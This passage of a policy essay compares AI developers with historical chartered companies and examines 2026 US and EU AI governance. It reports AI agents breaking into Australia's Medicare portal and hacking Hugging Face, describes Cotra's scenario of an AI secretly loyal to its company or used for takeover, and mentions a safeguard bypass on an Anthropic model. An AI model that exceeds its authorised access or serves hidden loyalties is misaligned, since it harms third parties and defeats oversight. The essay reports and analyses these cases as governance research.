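Free Press Journal describes these as obligations, while the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, describes them as requests. Reuters is closer to the legal position, because the accord is voluntary (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development*, 2026) and, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce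 it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the auditors will report to each company's own directors and that no public authority will see their findings. He also cites a break-in by an OpenAI agent as a reason to distrust companies that report on themselves. In June the agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

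Trump's defence was that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. Developers know their own models best, but if VandeHei is right about the NSA, at least one public agency can already inspect those models before release.

The agreement covers only the companies' own models, so it gives them no authority over anyone else. It does give them the government's consent to write most of the rules themselves for now. Earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI, and he described its development as a race with China, so the government appears to be choosing not to use its power to regulate. That choice may not be permanent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the text refers to future "laws or regulations", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start".

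The developers are also planning their own rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Its planned tasks include defining how companies should report incidents. If governments later adopted its standards, smaller developers would have to follow rules that their largest competitors had drafted.

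### Anthropic's delay in training

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait fourteen days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

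No public body ordered this delay, and none can stop Anthropic from ending it. The delay probably has little effect on the industry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and its competitors can keep training. One developer can therefore set its own pace but not the industry's, which is why some developers want an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together.

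### Elections and military commissions

AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, according to Mukunda. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the spending still worked as a warning to other politicians, which is plausible but hard to test from one race. The money was also split, because OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, or their executives, backed different candidates.

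National totals are harder to interpret because they often include cryptocurrency firms and other donors with different aims. One gift that clearly came from an AI developer was Anthropic's $20 million, announced in February 2026, to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Developers also lobby directly. Görgen reports that the day before the White House lunch, Amodei brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic AI risks.

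In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew of Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the Army part-time while keeping their civilian jobs. Their conflict of interest is much like that of M. J. Kelly of Bell Laboratories, who lobbied for AT&T while advising the Defense Department, though there is no evidence that the four have done the same for their companies. Unlike the East India Company's officers, who answered to the Company, they answer to the Army.

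### Competitors, chips and capital

In 2026 The Economist ranked AI executives below Henry Ford and John D. Rockefeller in power. Market share is one reason to agree. Rockefeller's group refined about nine-tenths of America's oil in 1879, while at least three companies now sell AI models of similar quality, and their ranking depends on the test. On the standard version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to results the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected in November 2026. Astra scored 100 per cent on a version of the test adapted for OpenAI's models.

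Downloadable models are close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, so a restricted release might give defenders about half a year before anyone can download a similar tool. Neither estimate includes the developers' unreleased models, which produced the findings on encryption.

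Developers also depend on other companies and on local communities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that computing power is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The chips come mostly from specialist suppliers such as Nvidia. The data centres need electricity and local consent, which developers have to bargain for because they lack the powers of a government. After the White House lunch, Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or help reduce energy costs, because communities across the country were opposing new data centres.

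All this is enormously expensive. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. High valuations help both companies raise funds but make them vulnerable if investors lose confidence.

Developers must also answer to ordinary courts. A legal advocacy group and a law firm are suing OpenAI because its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus.

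### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the US military used its Claude models. It wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose.

Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces operate.

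The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied this label to an American company.

Anthropic challenged both of the Pentagon's designations, which relied on different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to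 rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two rulings reached opposite results, but both can stand because they concern separate designations. The government has a good argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's usage terms, and a supplier that could change or withdraw a model during a military operation would have real power over the armed forces. Anthropic's best argument is about the penalty. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model, but after Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, it used a security label that also affected the company's business with other companies.

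The Pentagon could be harsh with Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. In the 1950s the same department had protected AT&T, which had no real substitute. Agencies still needed months to phase out Claude, and Mukunda cites reports that the military had used it in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that this threat, which treated Claude as essential, contradicted the other, which treated it as a danger.

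The government still needed Anthropic after the company lost the Pentagon's business. In December, officials were consulting it on how to disclose the weaknesses in the country's encryption, even though it was still classed as a supply-chain risk under a ruling it was contesting.

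## How long states took to respond

Parliament changed how the East India Company governed Bengal eight years after the Company gained the right to tax it, but took ninety-three years to remove the Company from India. Either figure could count as the response lag, so a fair comparison needs three dates for each company:

- The year it acquired the power.
- The year of the first binding limit, meaning a law, court order or formal undertaking that restricted the power.
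- The year a limit took effect in practice, so that the company could no longer use the power much as it liked.

| Company | Power acquired | First binding limit | Effective limit | Years to first limit | Years to effective limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | 1602, charter | 1786, partial state oversight | 1796, nationalization | 184 | 194 |
| East India Company in Bengal | 1765, right to collect taxes | 1773, Regulating Act | 1784, Board of Control | 8 | 19 |
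| Hudson's Bay Company | 1821, merger with its main rival | 1821, conditions in its trading licence | 1870, transfer to Canada | 0 | 49 |
| Standard Oil | About 1880, some 90 per cent of refining | 1890, Sherman Act | 1911, breakup | 10 | 31 |
| Bell System | 1907, start of Vail's campaign for a single network | 1913, Kingsbury Commitment | 1984, division | 6 | 77 |
| Anglo-Persian Oil | 1909, founding | 1914, British majority stake | 1951, nationalization by Iran | 5 | 42 |

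Every company except the Dutch one faced some limit within about ten years, but these first limits were weak. Most of the delay came between the first limit and one that worked, a gap of 11 years in Bengal, 21 for Standard Oil, 37 for Anglo-Persian, 49 for the Hudson's Bay Company and 71 for Bell.

### How the choice of dates changes the result

For Bengal, counting from 1765, Britain took 8 years to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, 19 to pass Pitt's India Act of 1784, 48 to open the India trade in 1813 and 93 to transfer control to the Crown in 1858. Counting from the battle of Plassey in 1757 adds eight years to each figure. The 48-year figure is misleading because the Company had held its trade monopoly since 1600, 213 years before the trade was opened.

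Ministers gained the final say on policy in 1784, which is the case for treating that year as the effective date. The Company's officials in India did not behave as if much had changed. In July 1785 the council in Bengal told a Maratha ruler that nobody should read the new Act as weakening the Company's "actual authority", according to Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. But the state's position had improved a great deal since 1769, when the Crown asked the Company to give a royal naval commander a vote in its councils in India. The directors refused and let him join only in discussions of war and peace that involved the king's forces.

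The lags in the other rows depend just as much on the dates chosen. Standard Oil's lag grows from 31 years to 39 if it starts with the Cleveland purchases of 1872, and shrinks to 12 if it starts with the New Jersey holding company of 1899. Someone who thinks price regulation worked would end Bell's lag in 1934, after 27 years instead of 77. The Hudson's Bay Company's lag is 200 years if counted from its charter of 1670, although the company had little control of the trade for most of that time.

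Britain bought a majority stake in Anglo-Persian only five years after the company's founding, sooner than any other state responded, but it did so to secure its oil rather than to restrain the company, and the directors it appointed never used their veto. Iran did want to limit the company, but took 42 years to do so and then, after the coup of 1953, lost much of what it had gained.

### Causes of delay

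States were slow to take the first step mainly because they had poor information. Parliament paid little attention to India before the 1760s, and it depended on letters that took months to arrive. Ohio said it did not learn of the Standard Oil trust until almost eight years after the owners signed the agreement, which was too late to take away the company's charter. Lack of information explains much less of the delay after that. New York's legislators publicized Standard's freight rates in 1879, thirty-two years before the breakup.

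Legislators' financial interests mattered most in the cases of the two East India companies. Marcuzzi and Terzi write that family and patronage tied Dutch politicians and merchants so closely that attempts to restrain the Dutch company failed. British MPs also owned East India stock, but the Regulating Act still passed by a huge majority.

A state that depended on a company's revenue or services had a reason to leave it alone. By 1781 the politician Thomas Pownall was equating the East India Company's collapse with "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". But a company that needed rescuing had to accept conditions, as the East India Company did in 1773. AT&T was in a stronger position because the armed forces needed its work but it did not need their money. With the Defense Department's help, it kept its supplier, Western Electric, in 1956, and its local companies remained tied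 to that supplier for another twenty-eight years.

Marcuzzi and Terzi also argue that Britain left the East India Company largely unregulated because it feared losing ground to foreign rivals. Rivalry probably mattered less in Bengal than they suggest, since the disputes of 1767 and 1773 were mainly about money and chartered rights. Fear of the Soviet Union did more to protect the oil companies in 1953 than fear of rivals had done for the East India Company.

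Legal loopholes caused the longest delay in the case of Standard Oil. Ohio won in court in 1892, but the group reorganized under New Jersey law, and the federal government did not break it up until 1911, nineteen years after the Ohio ruling. The Hudson's Bay Company was protected instead by a permanent charter that government lawyers were unwilling to challenge.

### What made states act sooner

An expiring charter or licence forced the state to make a decision by a set date. The Hudson's Bay Company's request to renew its licence led ministers to plan an inquiry in 1856, and the East India Company lost its India monopoly when its privileges came up for renewal in 1813. The renewal date alone did not end the monopoly. Bogart attributes its loss to the falling value of the customs duties it brought in, the growing influence of provincial manufacturers and the assassination of the prime minister,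 Spencer Perceval, in 1812. Perceval's death weakened the Company's political connections, so the 48-year figure is partly due to chance.

States legislated fastest in response to fiscal crisis and war. The East India Company's directors discovered in July 1772 that they were short of cash, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act the next year. The rebellion in India began in May 1857, and Parliament ended the Company's rule fifteen months later. In 1914, during a naval arms race with Germany, the Commons approved the government's purchase of a stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company within weeks of the agreement.

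Governments responded more slowly to scandal. Ida Tarbell published her history of Standard Oil in 1904, the US government sued the company in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911.

Marcuzzi and Terzi's view that reform comes only after a crisis fits Bengal well, but no comparable emergency preceded the breakup of Standard Oil or Bell. One likely reason is that the United States had a general antitrust law from 1890, so prosecutors could sue in an ordinary year without persuading a legislature to act, although the lawsuit might take a decade.

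### The end of the Dutch East India Company

The Dutch company's charter of 1602 also expired, after twenty-one years, but this did the state little good. According to the historian F. S. Gaastra's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* (Nationaal Archief), shareholders complained in 1622–23 and gained slightly more say, but nothing important changed. At later renewals, he writes, towns and provinces traded their support for privileges such as extra directorships. In wartime the States General, the republic's federal assembly, sometimes asked for money or naval help.

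Hardly anyone used a renewal of the Dutch East India Company's charter to question how the company behaved in Asia until late in the eighteenth century. The charter entitled the original investors to their capital back after ten years, but the States General helped the directors ignore this term, and they never returned the money.

An expiry date on a charter helps only if someone with a vote on renewal wants to change the terms. British merchants used renewals to demand entry to the trade, but in the Netherlands the people with bargaining power mostly wanted a larger share of the company's benefits.

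The Dutch East India Company's business in Asia consistently lost money in the eighteenth century, so it relied on selling Asian goods at home. When war with Britain broke out in 1780, no fleets returned, the company could hold no sizeable auctions, and it lost its credit almost at once. A political compromise in 1786 created a new department to supervise the Amsterdam office, by far the largest of the company's six. Two years later the province of Holland gave the company 21 million guilders on the basis of a reform plan. By 1789–90, according to *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh as Commissioner-General (1791–1799)* (1985), the company's debts in the Netherlands had reached 91.1 million guilders, and its deficit that year was 11.3 million. Holland's aid would have covered less than two years of deficits at that rate.

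French troops invaded in 1795 and the old republic fell. Early in 1796 the new government replaced the directors with a committee, and on 1 January 1800 it revoked the company's charter. By the time the state took control, the company was already ruined. Earlier supervision might not have saved it, because its administrative costs had risen and its profitable trade with Japan had nearly disappeared, but it would have given the state a chance to act before the company went bankrupt.

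### Why famous cases mislead

The median of the six lags to an effective limit is about 45 years. That figure is a poor forecast because the sample consists of companies famous for growing very powerful, and companies that governments restrain early rarely grow that powerful. French kings, for example, controlled their East India companies from the start, so those companies had almost no response lag, and they never became as powerful as the English or Dutch companies.

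Quick responses are easy to overlook. For example, about a year after the sale of BP shares in 1987, Britain ordered Kuwait to cut the stake it had built up in the company. Britain already had a competition authority with the power to investigate, and Kuwait had not had time to turn its shares into influence.

The table also omits companies that no state has yet restrained, which makes governments look more successful than they are. SpaceX's lag, for example, is at least several years and still growing, but it cannot go in the table because it has no end date. The two errors bias the table in opposite directions, and it is impossible to tell which is larger without a full list of powerful companies, including obscure and unfinished cases.

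### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a general explanation for why control comes late. While a technology is new, society could control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that control is "costly and slow". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes a related case for acting early on limited information, because a better-informed response may come too late to work.

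In the company cases, late control was possible but expensive, which fits the second half of the dilemma. Canada paid the Hudson's Bay Company in cash and land, and Indian taxpayers funded the East India Company's dividend for forty years. The first half, lack of knowledge, explains the delay less well, at least for Standard Oil, whose methods were public long before the federal government sued.

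According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and he advised governments to prefer decisions that are cheap to reverse. He recommended keeping several technologies available, favouring many small units over a few huge ones, and avoiding high fixed costs when nobody knows how expensive a mistake would be. This approach gives up some economies of scale. He also warned that competition between firms or countries can make control harder, because everyone concentrates on improving the same technology and stops looking for alternatives.

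Some critics object that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply, as if engineers finished a technology before society reacted to it. They think there is a middle period when people know something about the effects and can still change the design. Collingridge replied that the story of any technology obviously includes its social and institutional side.

Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could influence others with more power. This is the more damaging criticism when his theory is applied to chartered companies. The people of Bengal knew about the famine of 1770 as it happened, but they had no vote in the Parliament that could have restrained the Company. A theory in which "society" learns and then acts leaves out the possibility that the people who know about a harm have no power to stop it.

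### The pace of AI and the pace of lawmaking

Legal scholars call the law's failure to keep up with technology the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as worsening Collingridge's dilemma. One measure of how fast AI is advancing is the time horizon used by METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

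METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reviews METR's original data, in which the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR now estimates a faster doubling since 2023, every 129 days (margin of error 104 to 158 days), or about sevenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

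These figures are rough. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. As of October, it had not published time horizons for several newer models, so even the measurements were lagging behind model releases.

The European Union passed the most comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delays to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

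If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about fivefold during the sixteen-month postponement. At one doubling every 129 days, it would grow almost fourteenfold:

- 16 months ÷ 7 months ≈ 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3 ≈ 5
- 487 days ÷ 129 days ≈ 3.8 doublings, and 2^3.8 ≈ 14

This comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a rule about fair hiring does not become obsolete when models can handle longer programming tasks. The postponement also did not change any duty that already applied, according to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

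The same regulation contained a much faster response, a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than five months after lawmakers adopted it. It targets a specific harm that is easy to recognize, and it did not have to wait for the late technical standards. The lag is much longer if measured from the appearance of apps that "undress" women in photographs, which had existed since at least 2019.

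The United States has no comparable general law. By February 2026, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 AI bills and state legislators about 1,200, according to Brookings. Most bills never become law, so these numbers are better evidence of legislators' concern about AI than of how much they control it.

But governments do not always need a new law. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that AI, unlike space travel and the early internet, mostly speeds up or changes activities that existing authorities already oversee. In June 2026, the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models. The controls worked quickly, but Congress did not write them to judge whether a model is safe to release.

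## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

In June 2026, one order from the US Commerce Department took two leading AI models off the market. Parliament had no such control over the East India Company in the 1760s. Writers who compare AI developers with the Company mostly agree that private firms have become too powerful, but they disagree about which governments are losing power to these firms and whether those governments could still take it back.

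### The published comparisons

William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, is the most confident that governments could control technology companies. In *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo*, first published in The New York Times in August, Dalrymple (2026) concedes that these companies have no standing armies or territory, but he thinks they are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company at its height. Common Dreams quotes his conclusion that "states can master corporations". He thinks the instruments for doing so still exist and governments lack only "the political nerve to use them".

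Political will only partly explains how Britain gained control over the East India Company. Lord North could impose terms in 1773 because the Company needed a loan, and Parliament could open the India trade in 1813 because the Company's privileges were about to expire. AI developers raise money from private investors and have no charter to renew, so even a determined government would need other tools.

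Dalrymple measures corporate power partly by market value, noting that Nvidia is worth more than $5 trillion, about as much as Germany produces in a year. But market value reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so comparing it with one year's output is a mistake, and it doesn't give a company the power to tax.

Dalrymple is more convincing on dependence. The blog post *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus* (Joe is Wypoxic, 2026) quotes his account of the Tea Act, which Parliament passed in 1773 to help the rescued Company sell its surplus tea in America. Dalrymple says the Act lost Britain thirteen colonies, and that the country bore the loss rather than the shareholders. The colonists had other grievances, and Parliament also halved the shareholders' dividend, but the Act is still a good example of a government that rescued a company and then made laws for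 its benefit.

Chesterman is less hopeful. He thinks the most important divide in AI is between public and private power, not between rival countries. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Users have an interest in restraining developers but no leverage over them, and the developers, who could restrain themselves, have no interest in limiting their own profits.

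Chesterman sees little hope in international law. Governments do not want an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only encouraged companies to obey the law. Nuclear diplomacy began after Hiroshima, but AI has had no comparable disaster, and he fears that global institutions may come too late to prevent even the second AI emergency.

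His account of leverage fits the US government badly, since the Commerce Department had both a reason and the means to restrain Anthropic in June. The account fits other countries better. More than a hundred of them belong to none of the main international efforts to govern AI.

*The Invisible Charter* is about countries like these, which cannot inspect, copy or refuse the foreign models they use. In its account, a country first relies on a developer's technology, then accepts the developer's norms, and finally loses "cognitive sovereignty", roughly the ability to think and decide for itself. There is good evidence for the first step. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The loss of cognitive sovereignty is much harder to test.

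The June episode also complicates the paper's argument, because Washington, not Anthropic, made the decision that cut off foreign users. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) fits the episode better, as it describes technology companies as increasingly the instruments of state power, much as the East India Company once was for the Crown.

### How a short lead could become decisive

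Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting and risk, worries about the state where the leading developer is based. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) starts from the premise that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already need it to repair flaws before attackers find them, and she expects every country's armed forces to depend on it eventually.

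That would be less dangerous if several companies sold similar models, as they do now. Cotra says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But she expects AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. If research went ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at today's pace. The leader's AI might then overwhelm any defence its competitors' models could provide.

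In one scenario Cotra describes, an AI company might sell its AI to the police and the army, which would then depend on a system that could be secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive. In the other, the company might keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Much depends on how fast the research speeds up, which Cotra treats as uncertain. Experiments need chips and electricity, and the supply of these would not grow tenfold just because the researchers worked faster. Competitors might also copy or steal the leader's methods.

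Governments could also step in, because a developer's servers, money and employees are all in territory that states control (GZERO Media, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*). *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways to use that control, such as restricting a company's supply of chips, cutting it off from the electricity grid or requiring outside safety tests.

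Competition and the reach of the state are the best reasons to think AI developers are weaker than the Company was. But officials can act on a dangerous lead only if they know about it. Even after the open rebellion of 1857, Parliament took more than a year to remove the Company from India. On Cotra's assumptions, a developer could pull far ahead in less time than that, using an unreleased model.

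The old companies also needed many people who could refuse orders. The East India Company's rule in India ended because its own soldiers mutinied. If AI did most of a developer's work, the chief executive would have fewer employees who might disobey, resign or talk to a journalist, so in this respect the historical cases probably understate the danger. Disobedience was not always a safeguard, though, since Clive and Wellesley conquered territory without waiting for London's permission. With an obedient workforce, some of those conquests might not have happened, but the directors could also have had any conquest they wanted carried out.

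### Which mechanisms are at work

AI developers lack the legal privilege that defined a chartered company. No government has given one an exclusive right to build or sell models, and developers do not need a licence. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

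Restrictions later that month were closer to a grant. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic could offer its strongest model, Mythos 5, only to American organizations that the government had approved, and that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the administration's request. Unlike a charter, these limits applied to buyers rather than sellers. But if they became routine, developers with good connections in Washington would have an advantage over newcomers.

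Chartered companies operated under weak law, which is only partly true of AI developers. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that the companies made their own rules because they traded where no European legal order could reach them. AI developers are subject to ordinary law and can be sued, but the law on the models themselves is weak. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers that take part in the testing set up by the June order still decide when to release a model, and that the government has no veto.

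Foreign rivalry is the best-documented mechanism. Trump postponed an earlier version of his AI executive order because he worried it could "get in the way" of competing with China, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). That version would have let the government examine models for up to 90 days before release, while the final version allows up to 30. This is more direct evidence of forbearance than any Marcuzzi and Terzi offer for SpaceX, because the president gave his reason.

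Yet the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic less than two weeks after Trump signed this one. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model that could have helped hackers. National security was therefore used to argue against a general rule and, within the same month, for stopping particular models.

Political influence is harder to isolate. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the order's postponement to industry concerns about overregulation. Fear of China was also a reason to postpone it, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Dalrymple's main example is Elon Musk, who spent millions to help elect Trump and then, while running the Department of Government Efficiency, assumed powers that traditionally belong to Congress. But he later quarrelled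 with Trump, so his influence did not amount to control. Developers also fund opposing sides in the debate over regulation, which weakens them as a group.

The US government for now depends on the AI industry more than on any one firm, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed. Other countries have fewer choices, and some are trying to build "sovereign AI" on their own soil. Yew and colleagues describe this as a bargain in which companies supply the computing equipment and countries provide land and resources. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India as part of such a programme. It has also lobbied Japan's government to generate more electricity for AI.

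A country can own its data centres and still depend on a foreign supplier for chips and skills. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes India's answer as "managed interdependence", which means keeping the most sensitive infrastructure at home, supporting Indian languages and continuing to work with foreign companies. This limits the damage if a foreign supplier cuts off access, but it would not replace a leading foreign model. Some governments have also turned to diplomacy. EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return* notes that Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017 and that the EU's diplomatic service opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022.

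Distance no longer protects AI developers as it protected the Company's men in Bengal, but secrecy can have much the same effect. Singh and Reuel cite OpenAI's refusal to disclose the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4. Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because a developer can use one for months before any customer sees it. The recent findings on encryption came from such models, and the public learned of them when the companies and the NSA chose to speak.

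### Burke's four conditions

Burke thought the Company should lose its powers only if the abuse affected something important, was serious, was habitual, and could not be cured while the Company stayed as it was. Abuse by AI developers would easily meet the first condition, given what their models can do to computer systems and encryption.

AI developers' record does not yet meet the second condition. The worst known abuses include break-ins by AI agents, such as the one at Medicare that OpenAI was late to report, but none compares with the ruin of Oudh or a famine that killed millions.

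More than one developer has reported break-ins, so they were not a single accident. But Burke used "habitual" to describe something worse than repeated accidents, officials who enriched themselves year after year while the directors knew about it. A developer would come close to this if it kept using a system that it knew was causing the same kind of harm, or if it hid one incident after another. Three or four late reports from the same company, each after a promise to do better, would probably count as a habit, though one would not.

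The histories of the Company and OpenAI both raise doubts about whether a company can correct itself. In 1782 the Company's directors voted to remove Hastings, but the shareholders made them reverse the decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but Chesterman recounts that within days he was back and new directors had replaced the board. The board had not proved any abuse, so the case against Altman was much weaker than the case against Hastings. Still, the episode is evidence that a board may be unable to enforce a decision against a powerful executive, and the White House agreement of September 2026 relies on committees of such boards. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, which nobody ordered, is evidence that a company can restrain itself.

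By Burke's standard, there is not yet a case for taking away developers' powers. But he set that standard for cancelling rights that Parliament had sold, and a legislature needs much less evidence to make companies report accidents. His conditions are also a poor guide to irreversible harm because, if Cotra is right, the first great abuse might come from a company already too strong to stop. Adam Smith's approach works better for such harm, because he objected to the conflict of interest in a merchant government without waiting for proof of abuse.

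### Who could revoke a power nobody granted

Burke also relied on the fact that Parliament had granted the Company's power. The state where an AI developer is incorporated is a weak substitute for Parliament. Corporations exist only because states allow them to, but anyone can register one, so registration confers no special power. A company can also reorganize in another state, as Standard Oil did in New Jersey to escape Ohio's courts.

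Taxpayers have a different claim. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that public investment produced much of the technology behind AI, including the internet and the basic research that made deep learning possible. That is a good moral argument for sharing the benefits, but governments did not pay for the research on the condition that they could control what companies built with it.

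The same paper argues that developers present artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as a private achievement important enough to justify private authority over how to govern it. Burke, by contrast, held that the more power someone had over other people, the stronger their duty to answer to those people.

A legislature can regulate a company without settling who granted the company its power. Congress passed the Sherman Act against firms it had never chartered, and the courts used it to break up Standard Oil. The lack of a grant matters more to people outside the developer's home country, because their parliaments can ban a foreign model but cannot make its developer keep supplying it or change how it trains the next one.

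### Remedies and the conditions they need

| Remedy | What made it work before | Whether that holds for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic renewal | Privileges that expired, and people with votes who wanted new terms | Only for government contracts |
| Supervision | Officials who saw decisions in advance and could change them | Partly, because testing is voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Customers whom the dominant firm did not control | Mostly, but access could also help attackers |
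| Breakup | A general antitrust law and a firm with separable parts | The law exists, but no single developer dominates |
| Takeover | A crisis, and staff who went on working for the state | No such crisis yet, and staff could leave |

Government contracts, which Marcuzzi and Terzi offer as a substitute for an expiring charter, may already give officials some leverage. TechTarget warns that companies with federal contracts may in practice have to take part in the "voluntary" testing. An expert quoted in CPO Magazine says that voluntary standards gain force once buyers and insurers expect them.

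The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed two limits to this approach. First, Anthropic kept raising money after it lost the contract, so the loss did not ruin the company. Second, the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions on how it could use the model. Renewal gives whoever holds office leverage they can use for any purpose. A licence from Congress with an expiry date would also cover private sales, but the June order expressly excludes licensing.

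Supervision has better foundations than it had in 1784. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, considers the center's technical expertise significant. The June order added classified testing by national security agencies. But these testers have no formal power to change a model or stop its release, whereas the Board of Control could rewrite a dispatch. Testing before release also misses the case that worries Cotra most, a model that the developer uses only internally.

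Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest putting a government representative on the board of a critical company, and cite the Regulating Act of 1773 as the precedent. But that Act established a governor-general in Bengal and did not put a government director on the East India Company's board in London. Anglo-Persian Oil is a closer precedent because the British government did appoint directors to its board, but it is a discouraging one because they never used their veto.

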